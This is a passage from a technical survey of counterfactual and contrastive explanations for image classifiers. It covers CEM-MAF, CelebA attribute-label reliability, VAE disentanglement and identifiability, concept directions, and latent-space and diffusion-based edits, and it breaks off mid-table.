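If a lesion's number for darkness is −2, raising it to 0 makes the lesion darker, which is an addition. The deletion penalty stays at zero and the sparsity penalty falls by 2β, so the objective favours an addition that the classification may not require. The latent distance term limits this effect. If the number rises by d, the sparsity penalty and latent distance term add up to β(2 − d) + νd², which is smallest at d = β/(2ν). With the weights for lesions, every attribute that starts well below zero would rise by 0.5, before accounting for the classifier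 or the pixel distance. For Fashion-MNIST, where β is 0.01, the rise is a negligible 0.005.

Deletions are much harder in these datasets. If the darkness of a lesion starts at 2, lowering it adds 99 per unit to the penalty down to zero and 101 per unit below that. The rule therefore discourages deletions better for lesions than for faces, though the penalty no longer measures "as few additions as possible".

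A more basic difficulty is the choice of direction. Luss and colleagues show six lesions with their pertinent negatives:

| Original class | New class | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | nevus | rounder |
| Benign keratosis | melanoma | darker |
| Basal cell carcinoma | nevus | rounder, lighter |
| Vascular lesion | basal cell carcinoma | more oval, smaller |
| Vascular lesion | nevus | more defined border |
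| Nevus | vascular lesion | rounder, smaller |

Some of these changes match what doctors look for. Melanomas tend to be asymmetrical because their cells grow quickly and irregularly, so it makes sense that a rounder one would be classified as a mole. But the table is odd as a list of additions. If a higher number means a darker lesion, then a lighter lesion has lost something, and "rounder" and "more oval" cannot both be increases in the same quantity. The ten latent numbers may include several that affect the same property in opposite directions, in which case the search can change that property in either direction and the ban on deletions restricts very little.

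Adding bangs has a clear meaning because bangs are either present or absent. Size and darkness, like pixel colour, have no value that represents absence, so a pertinent negative for these features is hard to distinguish from an ordinary counterfactual.

### Pertinent positives still depend on masks

The generator plays no part in finding pertinent positives. For these, Luss and colleagues return to cutting pieces out of the photograph. They divide it into 200 superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, and look for a small set that keeps the original class on its own. A mask M holds a 1 for each patch to keep and a 0 for each patch to blank out. If x_M is the masked picture, the sum to minimise is

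γ Σᵢ max(gᵢ(x_M) − gᵢ(x₀), 0) + β‖M‖₁ + c · max(s_rival − s_original, −κ).

The attribute penalty now applies to increases instead of decreases, since blanking out part of a face should not add makeup to it. The β term limits the number of patches, and the last term rewards scoring the original class above all others.

Searching over masks of zeros and ones is difficult, so the program first lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1. The penalty applies directly to the mask, so the program can again use a solver that shrinks entries to zero. It then ranks the patches by their mask values and restores them one at a time, starting with the highest, until the model predicts the original class again.

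In the notebook, this takes six patches. With only the first, the classifier predicts "young man, not smiling". Adding the second changes the prediction to "young man, smiling", and adding the third changes it back. The fourth and fifth make no difference. The sixth changes the prediction to "old man, not smiling", the same as for the full photograph.

The program tried the patches in only one order, so a smaller set might also work. The notebook's introduction describes a pertinent positive as a set of high-level features that must all be present, so that losing any one would change the class. The method does not establish this, because it outputs patches rather than high-level features and shows only that they are sufficient against a blank background. Only the sixth patch is known to be necessary there, given the other five. In the complete photograph, the classifier might assign the same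 class without any of the six.

CEM-MAF can therefore add high cheekbones to a whole face but cannot remove them from one. When it removes something, it leaves scraps of skin and hair on an empty background. The classifier and the attribute functions were trained on whole faces, so the scraps are unlike anything in their training data, and the biases that Jain and colleagues measured are likely to apply. In the February 2020 version, Luss and colleagues report pertinent positives for nevus that consist of a single superpixel, which they attribute to a heavy bias towards that class in the data. The classifier may already have been close to classifying the blank background as a nevus.

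Luss and colleagues recognise that the two kinds of explanation come from different spaces, and argue that users need both because they give complementary information. The attribute functions would also allow a latent version of the pertinent positive. The search could lower as many of the gᵢ as possible without changing the class, then report the attributes it could not lower. For a smiling woman, it might remove the makeup and bangs but have to keep the cheekbones.

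### Comparison with LIME and Grad-CAM

The paper's main numerical comparison covers pertinent positives, so it tests the masks and not the latent additions. The evidence for pertinent negatives consists of example pictures and a user study.

Luss and colleagues compared the patches that CEM-MAF kept with those that LIME and Grad-CAM selected. Grad-CAM is a heat-map method that uses gradients inside a convolutional network to find the regions that most raise a class's score. The researchers used at least 100 images from each dataset. Each face or lesion image has 200 superpixels. For Fashion-MNIST, they used each image's 784 individual pixels so they could also compare the 2018 method, which cannot use superpixels.

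| Dataset | Method | Superpixels or pixels kept | Original class kept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CEM-MAF | 11.1 | 100% | −0.57 |
| | LIME | 66.0 | 56.8% | −0.41 |
| | Grad-CAM | 32.0 | 32.6% | 0.11 |
| Skin lesions | CEM-MAF | 25.8 | 100% | −0.73 |
| | LIME | 79.3 | 98.9% | −0.61 |
| | Grad-CAM | 174 | 97.4% | −0.42 |
| Clothes | CEM-MAF | 52.1 | 100% | −0.50 |
| | LIME | 236 | 95.1% | −0.47 |
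| | Grad-CAM | 330 | 58.0% | 0.19 |
| Shoes | CEM-MAF | 38.9 | 100% | −0.41 |
| | LIME | 240 | 100% | −0.58 |
| | Grad-CAM | 210 | 78.8% | −0.27 |

CEM-MAF reaches 100% by construction, as Luss and colleagues say, because it keeps restoring patches until the class returns. LIME and Grad-CAM rank regions by influence without checking whether the selected regions are enough for the class. A fairer test would restore patches in LIME's order until the class returned, then compare the number needed with CEM-MAF's 11.1.

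The number of patches a method may select makes a large difference. In the February 2020 version, Grad-CAM selected 95.6 superpixels per lesion and kept the class half the time. In the final version, it selected 174, most of the picture, and kept the class 97.4% of the time. The low figures for faces are less surprising because a face keeps its class only if age, sex and smile all stay the same after masking. If the three were independent, Grad-CAM's 32.6% would mean that each stayed the same about 69% of the time.

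Small sets are not necessarily good explanations either. The search looks directly for patches that produce the right answer on a blank background, and some of these may work for reasons no person would accept. Luss and colleagues found that some face images needed only two superpixels, and they suggest that such cases could be used to identify classifiers that rely on too little relevant information.

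The rank correlation is more informative because no method is guaranteed to score well on it. The researchers added the selected pieces in each method's order of importance and checked whether the classifier's confidence rose each time. A score of −1 means it rose at every step. CEM-MAF did clearly better than both alternatives on faces and lesions. On clothes, its lead over LIME (−0.50 against −0.47) was smaller than the reported margins of error, and on shoes LIME did better.

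## Where do the latent features come from, and do they mean what their names say?

The AIX360 notebook reported "Added High_Cheekbones" because the output of a small neural network had risen. The explanation is correct only if that output tracks high cheekbones. Researchers can obtain such features in several ways, and methods that need fewer human labels generally leave more of the naming until after the features are learned.

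### Classifiers trained on labelled attributes

For faces, Luss and colleagues trained each attribute function on 10,000 CelebA images and the labels supplied with them. The training requires a yes-or-no label for every attribute of every image, and each feature is named after its label. Each function learns whatever visual patterns best predict its label, including patterns that reflect the labellers' habits and mistakes.

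CelebA's creators say only that a professional labelling company annotated the images. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, checked the labels in two ways. Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the images for all 40 attributes. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the collection and compared the labels of the two copies, on a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for random labels. These are the results for the notebook's 12 attributes:

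| Attribute | Images on which the two people disagreed (of 1,000) | Inconsistency between duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | 37 | 0.096 |
| Blonde hair | 101 | 0.083 |
| Lipstick | 133 | 0.063 |
| Bangs | 150 | 0.083 |
| Heavy makeup | 181 | 0.103 |
| Black hair | 232 | 0.144 |
| Brown hair | 284 | 0.226 |
| Bags under the eyes | 284 | 0.230 |
| Narrow eyes | 394 | 0.265 |
| Oval face | 466 | 0.290 |
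| Pointy nose | 490 | 0.425 |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 0.136 |

Two people labeling by coin toss would disagree on about 500 images, so agreement on the last three attributes was close to chance. These three had the lowest agreement of all 40 attributes, and the notebook uses all three. Three of the six face explanations in Luss and colleagues' paper add high cheekbones or an oval face.

The duplicates agree fairly well on high cheekbones. Only 343 pairs have conflicting labels, compared with about 2,520 expected from random labelling. The company's labellers seem to have followed a stable rule that two newcomers did not share. The rule may have involved smiling. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, grouped the attributes by how often they occur together, and describe smiling and high cheekbones as related to expression. A network trained on these labels may therefore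 measure raised cheeks, which would explain why the notebook's search "added high cheekbones" to make a man smile.

Agreement between people doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only one attribute in the table, grey hair. Yet when the researchers checked a sample of CelebA's own labels, 17% of the faces labelled grey-haired did not have grey hair. People also label goatees consistently, but 57% of the positive labels for goatees were wrong.

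Random labelling mistakes do limited harm because a network trained on thousands of images can average them out, but the network will learn systematic mistakes. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports that errors in the label "mouth slightly open" correlate with smiling, blur and high cheekbones. Training with an explicit model of these errors recovered part of the performance lost to the bad labels. Wu and colleagues corrected the same label across the collection, checking 60,858 images by hand, and got a substantially different and more accurate classifier.

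Some attributes have no correct label. Park and He treat "attractive" as a social judgement, and found that signs of age and masculinity reduce the chance of being labelled attractive more for women than for men. An attribute function trained on these labels would apply different standards to women and men under the same name. *Attention IoU* (2025) lists heavy makeup, which CEM-MAF uses, among the attributes that earlier studies found to be inconsistently labelled.

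Luss and colleagues left it to future work to study how robust their explanations are to errors in the attribute functions. The studies of CelebA's labels show that better labels make better attribute classifiers, but they did not test contrastive explanations. A rough calculation suggests small errors could matter. If each of 11 functions wrongly registered an increase in 5% of edits, independently of the others, 43% of explanations would name at least one attribute that the edit had not added. The functions could also miss real changes. The search penalizes attributes that these small networks detect, so it favours changes they miss, much as an adversarial attack does.

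Luss and colleagues suggest optimising the attribute functions jointly with the explanation. That might make the two fit together better, but if the functions were adjusted for each picture, "bangs" would mean something slightly different in each explanation.

### Disentangled latent variables

For lesions and clothes, Luss and colleagues used features that a VAE had learned from the images alone. A VAE has an encoder as well as a decoder. For each picture x, the encoder outputs a small cloud of possible latent values, q(z|x), with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent number. The decoder then tries to reconstruct the picture from a random point in the cloud. Training maximises

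average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the picture well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from a fixed target p(z). This target is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the latent numbers are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. For a single latent number, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), which is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1.

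Since the target treats the latent numbers as independent, training pushes them somewhat towards being disentangled, so that each controls a single factor of the image. A variant called β-VAE strengthens this push by multiplying the second term by a number β greater than 1. But this pulls the cloud for every picture towards the same Gaussian, so the latent numbers carry less information about the picture and reconstructions become blurry.

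Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, avoid much of this by putting the pressure on the whole collection instead of each picture. Their DIP-VAE, which Luss and colleagues used, subtracts a penalty from the objective:

λ_od Σ_{i≠j} C_ij² + λ_d Σ_i (C_ii − 1)²

C is the covariance matrix of the latent numbers across all the pictures. The first sum is zero when no two latent numbers are correlated, and the second is zero when each has a variance of 1. The weights λ_od and λ_d control how much each sum counts.

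In the first version of the method, C covers only the means of the clouds, and in the second it also includes their spread. The first version makes every latent number vary from picture to picture, even if the data has fewer factors than the model has latent numbers. Kumar and colleagues warn that it can then split one factor across several latent numbers. Something similar may have happened with the lesions, where ten latent numbers describe only four properties.

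On CelebA, the first version of DIP-VAE reconstructed faces almost as well as an ordinary VAE, with an error of 0.090 per pixel against 0.088. A β-VAE with a similar disentanglement score had an error of 0.157. The score measures how much more accurately an attribute's best latent number predicts it than the second best does. DIP-VAE scored 3.69 and the ordinary VAE 0.35. These must be percentage points, since accuracy as a fraction can't exceed 1, so DIP-VAE's best latent number was on average less than four points ahead of the second best. Kumar and colleagues note that the score can be low even when disentanglement is good, if two latent numbers track the same attribute. Still, few facial attributes seem to have had their own latent number.

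The penalty can also work against accurate features. Kumar and colleagues point out that women in CelebA rarely have beards. Accurate latent numbers for sex and beards would be correlated, so the penalty would push training away from them. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) still includes the method's second version as a benchmark, on CelebA and other datasets.

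### Why images alone cannot determine the features

Even with uncorrelated factors and unlimited images, a VAE may learn the wrong features. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of two or more independent latent numbers can be remixed in infinitely many ways into a new set with exactly the same distribution, where each new number depends on all the old ones. Both sets can generate the same images equally often, so no method can identify the disentangled set from the images alone.

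A rotation is the simplest way to remix them, as Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Suppose that z₁ controls the darkness of a lesion and z₂ its size, and that both are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so it looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

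u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new number has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero, so they are independent standard Gaussians too. A second decoder could convert u back to z and draw the same lesion as the first. But raising u₁ makes the lesion darker and larger, while raising u₂ makes it lighter and larger. DIP-VAE's penalty is zero for both sets, so it can't be used to pick out the set that controls darkness and size separately.

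In contrastive explanations, what counts as an addition therefore depends on which of two equally good VAEs the researchers trained. Suppose an edit darkens a lesion by one unit without changing its size. In the first set of features, z₁ rises by 1, which is a single addition. In the second, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71, so CEM-MAF would treat the same edit as an addition and a deletion, and penalise it.

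The theorem also holds for distributions that look different after a rotation, such as uniform ones. However, it concerns arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real images may have structure that leads some models to the right solution.

To see how often this happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets whose true factors they knew. They compared six methods, including both versions of DIP-VAE, at six penalty strengths with 50 random starting points each. The method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The random start accounted for the rest. Measures computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Luss and colleagues had no labels for their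 lesions, so they could judge their VAE only by looking at the images it generated.

### Assumptions that make the features recoverable

Later researchers looked for assumptions under which only one set of features fits the data, not counting changes to the order of the latent numbers or the scale of each. Such features are called identifiable.

Khemakhem and colleagues use an additional observation for each image, such as its class label or recording time. They assume that the latent numbers are independent within each class and that their distributions differ enough between classes. Suppose darkness has a variance of 1 among both moles and melanomas, while size has a variance of 1 among moles and 4 among melanomas. The rotated numbers are still uncorrelated among moles, but among melanomas their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The class labels therefore rule out the rotation, though nobody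 has labelled darkness or size. Differences in the classes' averages alone are usually not enough.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) shows that features can be identifiable from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, even if nobody knows which factors or how many. If only the darkness of a lesion changes between two pictures, one number changes in the original set and two in the rotated set, so a method that looks for the fewest changes would choose the original.

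More recent work makes assumptions about how the factors affect the image. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) obtains identifiability from the independence of these effects, with minimal assumptions about how the factors are distributed. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require that small changes to two latent numbers affect the pixels in perpendicular directions:

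Σ over pixels of (∂x/∂zᵢ)(∂x/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every pair i ≠ j.

This holds if the two factors affect different pixels, or if their effects on shared pixels cancel out. A technical condition also excludes effects that appear only when several factors change together. The features are then identifiable if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or if each has a limited range and every combination of values is possible. The lesion example doesn't satisfy the first alternative, because both its factors are Gaussian. The second allows correlated factors such as altitude and temperature, since a heated room on a mountain is possible.

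Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data that met these conditions. The models often recovered the factors almost perfectly with the perpendicularity constraint and consistently failed without it. The constraint also helps explain why VAEs sometimes succeed. An ordinary VAE uses clouds whose axes line up with the latent numbers, which indirectly encourages perpendicular effects. When the researchers allowed more flexible clouds, a disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on simple three-dimensional scenes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on flat shapes.

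The theorem rules out unsupervised disentanglement only when no assumptions are made, so their result is compatible with it. They nevertheless present the result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It is unclear how well their assumptions fit photographs. For example, heavy makeup and lipstick both redden the lips, so their effects on the pixels overlap and are probably not perpendicular. Even when all the conditions hold, the mathematics doesn't determine what each latent number should be called.

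### Concept directions learned from examples

Users can also define a concept by collecting examples of it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the concept activation vector for this purpose. To define "striped", a user collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, and runs both sets through the classifier. At a chosen layer, the classifier represents each photograph as a vector of numbers, h. A separate linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of vectors, and the concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

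This needs far less labelling than CelebA's 40 attributes, and it works with the classifier's own representation. However, the direction captures everything that distinguishes the two sets. If most of the striped objects are zebras, the direction may partly mean "zebra" or "grass". *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) lists the cost of human supervision and the risk of biased annotation as the method's main drawbacks.

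A direction that detects a concept well may also be the wrong one for adding it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, start from a model in which

h = αs + βd.

Here s is the direction in which the network encodes the concept, α is how much of the concept is present, and βd is unrelated content. To measure α without interference from βd, a detector w must satisfy w·s = 1 and w·d = 0.

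Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers, where stripes are s = (1, 0) and grass is d = (1, 1). The stripe detector is then w = (1, −1), since it gives 1 for stripes and 0 for grass. But w also equals 2s − d. Although w correctly measures stripes, adding it to a photograph's representation adds two units of stripes and removes one unit of grass. The direction to add when editing, or writing direction, can be estimated by dividing the covariance between the representation and the detector's output by the variance of that output. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions together, without labelled examples. They use the detector to find where a concept appears and the writing direction to test how it affects the classifier's answer.

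### Directions named by text

Models such as CLIP remove the need for example images. They learn from pictures paired with text, and have one encoder for images and another for text, which place matching pictures and descriptions close together in a shared space. A user can obtain a direction for a concept c from two phrases:

direction for c = E("a photo of a striped object") − E("a photo of an object"),

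where E is the text encoder. Subtracting the neutral phrase removes what the two have in common. Here the name comes first and the direction follows from it.

Baia and Cavallaro use such directions to explain a classifier that labels photographs private or public. The classifier takes vectors from the shared space as input, so they can subtract a concept from a photograph's vector and run the classifier again without generating an image. Their method depends on concepts combining by addition, which they tested on 1,000 random pairs. For each pair, they compared the vector for a phrase naming both concepts with the sum of the separate vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for pairs and 0.53 for groups of three, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity for pairs is substantial, since synonyms of "car" averaged only 0.35 with each other, but it still corresponds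 to an angle of about 52 degrees between the phrase's vector and the sum.

They also found that adding the vector for "wedding" to an unrelated photograph made it more similar to "wedding". This is weak evidence that the direction has the right meaning, because adding a vector almost always moves the result towards that vector. The similarity to concepts already in the picture barely changed, which is more informative. Removing "baby" lowered the similarity to related phrases such as "one year old", as it should.

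The list of concepts is another source of error. An earlier method, CounTEX, searches the same list for every picture. Baia and Cavallaro found that its explanations for photographs from the privacy datasets were repetitive and often unrelated to what the picture showed. They instead have a language model describe each photograph and use only concepts from that description. This suits removing concepts, but a pertinent negative needs concepts that are absent from the photograph, which a description won't normally mention.

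### Sparse autoencoder dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder needs neither labels nor a list of concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions from the internal vectors that a model computes for many images, and represents each vector as a sum of a few of them. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, give the objective as

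minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − Ωcᵢ‖₂², with at most K non-zero entries in each cᵢ.

The vector hᵢ represents image i, with the average vector over all images subtracted. Each column of Ω is one direction in the dictionary, and cᵢ lists how much of each direction the image contains. An encoder learns to compute cᵢ from hᵢ. The dictionary can hold more directions than hᵢ has entries because the directions don't have to be perpendicular. One public dictionary for CLIP has 6,144 directions.

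The limit on non-zero entries is the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues' theorem requires. Suppose half the images contain only a collar, represented as (1, 0), and half contain only a hat, (0, 1). Each image uses one direction on the original axes but two after a 45-degree rotation, so with K = 1 the rotated dictionary can't reconstruct them. The method therefore recovers the original features if each image contains few of them. But if collars and hats always appeared together, a single "collar and hat" direction would represent them with one non-zero entry instead of two, and the limit would not favor learning them separately.

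### Naming the features afterwards

VAEs and sparse autoencoders output numbered features without names. People usually name a VAE's feature by latent traversal, which means varying one latent number while keeping the others fixed, and describing how the decoded picture changes. Luss and colleagues named their features this way.

A latent feature's name may describe only part of its effect. In the clothing explanations, "fabric" counts as an addition, but according to the caption of one traversal, raising that latent number removes a shirt's sleeves while adding fabric to its middle. On a sandal, it fills in the upper until the sandal becomes a sneaker or boot. The rule against deletions still permits the shirt edit because the latent number goes up. Another latent number lengthens the sleeves of a shirt or the heel of a shoe, and its name depends on the item. A traversal that starts from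 a few pictures may not reveal such differences.

No one can carefully name thousands of dictionary directions by hand. The standard approach is to look at the images that activate a direction most strongly. Bender and colleagues object that these images are hard to interpret when concepts occur together, since a direction whose top images show trains on tracks could represent trains, tracks or travel. The images also don't show whether the classifier uses the direction at all.

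Software can assign the names instead. Doumanoglou and colleagues use Network Dissection, which compares the image regions a detector responds to with regions that people have outlined and labelled, then names the detector after the best match. Their directions often scored substantially better on measures of interpretability than directions from two standard ways of decomposing a network's vectors. However, the software can only assign names of concepts that someone has annotated, so a direction for an unlabelled concept will get a poor score or the wrong name. Doumanoglou and colleagues call the procedure a best effort for this reason.

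CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose a word, has a much larger vocabulary. Bender and colleagues applied it to the public CLIP dictionary and corrected the names "bin", "travelling" and "tracks" after editing images along those directions. These corrections show that automatic names can be wrong for the directions that matter most to a decision. They don't provide an error rate for the dictionary, because they cover only three of its 6,144 directions, chosen because they affected one classifier of railway cars. Using CLIP to name directions inside CLIP may also hide mistakes, because the same confusion can affect both the direction and its name.

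## How is the edited image kept realistic?

Changing the value of a correctly named latent feature can still produce an unconvincing image. The search can leave the data manifold, and each kind of generator can lose part of the original photograph. Most methods that address these problems produce counterfactual images rather than pertinent negatives.

### Why a step in z differs from a step in pixels

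A search over pixels raises the score s of the desired class by repeatedly adding a small multiple of the gradient ∇ₓs to the picture. A classifier is trained only on pictures on the data manifold, so its training does not determine how the score should change when a picture moves off the manifold. The gradient can be large in directions that lead off the manifold, and following it adds noise.

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, search over z as Luss and colleagues do, but follow only the score's gradient:

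z ← z + λ ∇_z s(D(z)).

Here D is the generator and λ sets the step size. The effect on the picture depends on the generator's Jacobian, J, a table of how much each pixel value changes when each latent number rises slightly. By the chain rule, ∇_z s = Jᵀ∇ₓs, and a small change in z changes the picture by about J times that change. The picture therefore moves by about

λ J Jᵀ ∇ₓs.

The latent search differs from a pixel search only by the factor JJᵀ. Suppose that moving one unit in one latent direction shifts the picture by 10 units along the manifold, while moving one unit in another shifts it by 0.1 units away from the manifold. These two amounts are singular values of J, and they apply once when the gradient passes from the picture to z and again when the step passes back. JJᵀ therefore multiplies the two parts of the gradient by 100 and 0.01, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Even if the pixel gradient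 were 100 times larger away from the manifold than along it, the latent search would move 100 times as far along it as away from it.

A well-trained generator tends to have singular values like these. The clearest case is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into images and has one latent number for every pixel value. Each latent number has a spread of about 1, so in a direction where real images vary by only 0.1, the flow has to shrink its input about tenfold. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the off-manifold part of the step vanishes as the data's spread in off-manifold directions shrinks, if the flow's distribution is close enough to that of the data. For autoencoders and GANs, they need the stronger assumption that the generator can produce every image on the manifold.

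They tested this on points along a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space, where they could measure the distance to the manifold exactly. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance was 2.34 for ordinary gradient steps and 0.01 for steps in the latent space. On chest X-rays, searching the latent space of a flow for an "enlarged heart" mostly brightened the centre of the picture, which made the heart look bigger. Separately trained simple classifiers also assigned the new class to the flow's edits much more often than to the pixel edits.

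The proofs cover very small steps and nearly ideal generators. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) points out that standard decoders don't preserve the shape of the data, so an ordinary path through z can still leave the manifold. For example, if the real images form two separate clusters, a continuous path between them has to pass through images that belong to neither.

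*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures each latent step by how much it changes the picture. The method multiplies the latent gradient by G⁻¹, where G is JᵀJ plus a term for how quickly the decoder's uncertainty changes, and J is the decoder's Jacobian. Without the uncertainty term, the picture would move in the direction J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇ₓs, which is the part of the pixel gradient that small changes in the latent code z can produce. The singular values of J cancel out in this expression, so a direction with a singular value of 10 would count the same as one with a value of 0.1. The method must therefore rely on the uncertainty term, or on a generator with few off-manifold directions, to keep the picture realistic.

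### Finding z for a given photograph

Editing a particular photograph first requires a z that reproduces it. A normalizing flow can run backwards to find this z exactly, but each of its layers has to be as large as the image, which takes a lot of memory at high resolution.

An autoencoder computes the latent representation z in one pass through its encoder. The reconstruction is exact only if training was perfect and z has as many dimensions as the data manifold. In practice, the reconstruction loses some detail, and images from VAEs tend to be blurry.

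A GAN normally has no encoder, so a program has to search for a z whose picture resembles the photograph. It can compare pixels, or it can compare the internal activations h of another network:

minimise ‖h(D(z)) − h(x)‖ over z.

The search may find a poor match, and two different pictures may have nearly the same activations. There may also be no z that reproduces the photograph. When Dombrowski and colleagues inverted a GAN trained on celebrity faces, the reconstructions failed to reproduce one person's arm and altered detailed backgrounds. The edits then changed the backgrounds further.

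*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the same kind of gradient step to any ready-made generator with a small latent space, as long as it can encode images accurately. The missing arm shows that this condition is hard to meet. If a classifier relied on the arm's position, searching over this generator's z could not reveal it, and the explanation would have to use some other feature.

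A partial solution is to compare the edited image with the reconstruction instead of the photograph. Dombrowski and colleagues did this in the difference maps for their GANs and VAE, so the maps show only what the search changed. However, the classifier may already score the reconstruction differently from the photograph, and this comparison hides that difference.

### Editing with a diffusion model

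Diffusion models can start from the photograph itself. The program first mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, the photograph has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.87. Fine detail has mostly disappeared by then, but some of the overall layout remains.

A trained network then predicts the noise in x_t, and the program removes a little of it. The program repeats this until the image is clean, and at each step the network fills in detail that is plausible given what remains of the image. Without further guidance, the result would be a variation on the photograph that would not necessarily belong to another class.

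To steer towards class y, the program shifts the predicted noise by the classifier's gradient:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t).

By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes a picture more probable as a member of class y is the sum of two directions. The diffusion model supplies one, which makes the picture more probable regardless of class, and the classifier supplies the other, which makes class y more probable given the picture.

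The amount of noise added at the start controls how much of the image can change. With too little noise, the program can't replace the features that determine the class, and with too much, the edited image no longer shows the same person or scene as the original photograph.

### Classifiers that fail on noisy images

The formula applies the classifier to the noisy image x_t, but most classifiers are trained only on clean images. A second classifier trained on noisy images could supply the gradients, but the edit would then explain that classifier instead of the original one. Retraining against adversarial attacks has the same problem.

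The methods of 2022 and 2023 dealt with this in different ways. DiME (2022) never shows the classifier a noisy picture. At every step, it runs a separate denoising process to get a clean picture, computes the classifier's gradient there, and uses the gradient to adjust the noisy one. Oueslati and colleagues put the cost at around 1,800 steps per edited picture. A later version, FastDiME, estimates the clean picture in a single step:

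x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t.

According to Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, this made it roughly 20 times faster.

DVCE (2022) uses a second classifier that is robust to adversarial examples. If the two classifiers' gradients point in very different directions, DVCE projects the robust classifier's gradient onto a cone around the original classifier's. This keeps the edit fairly close to what the original classifier responds to, while the robust classifier discourages meaningless noise. But *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the robust classifier influenced the content of DVCE's edits and needs training data very similar to the original classifier's.

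ACE (2023) starts with an adversarial attack on the classifier and passes the altered image through a diffusion model's denoising process, which turns the attack's changes into realistic features. A second pass then confines the edit to the regions that changed most.

### What FID and LPIPS measure

Researchers usually report realism as the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass a set of real pictures and a set of edited ones through a pretrained network, then compare the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

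FID = ‖μ_real − μ_edit‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_edit − 2(Σ_real Σ_edit)^½).

For a single feature, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the squared difference between the means of the real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Lower scores are better. FID describes a whole set of images, so a few badly distorted faces may hardly affect it.

LPIPS measures how much an edited picture differs from its original. It compares the activations the two pictures produce at several layers of a neural network, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A score of zero means the network detects no difference.

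An unedited photograph has an LPIPS of zero, and a set of unedited photographs has an excellent FID, so these scores mean little without the flip rate. Both measures also depend on networks that adversarial changes can fool.

### LeapFactual and the classifier's boundary

Many searches stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place, so a digit just across it may be classified as a 6 without having the features of a real 6.

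Their method uses flow matching, which learns how to move points gradually from noise to data. During training, the program draws a noise vector z₀ and the latent representation z₁ of a real picture, picks a point between them,

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁,

and trains a network to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ from that point. The network also receives the class that the classifier gave the picture. Following its velocities forwards turns noise into a picture of the chosen class, and following them backwards turns a picture into noise.

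The program edits a picture in "leaps", each of which moves the picture's latent representation, z, backwards towards noise under its current class, then forwards under the desired class. The network receives the class separately, so the noise mainly needs to preserve everything else, such as the slant of the handwriting. A full leap replaces the class completely, but the program normally takes many small leaps and checks the classifier's prediction after each. It can then add "injection" leaps, which move slightly further forwards than backwards, to carry the picture past the classifier's decision boundary.

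Cao and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with measurable properties. The changes in the table are relative to the VAE's reconstruction, so they exclude reconstruction error.

| Method | Classified as intended | Change in area | Change in stroke thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over z | 82.8% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
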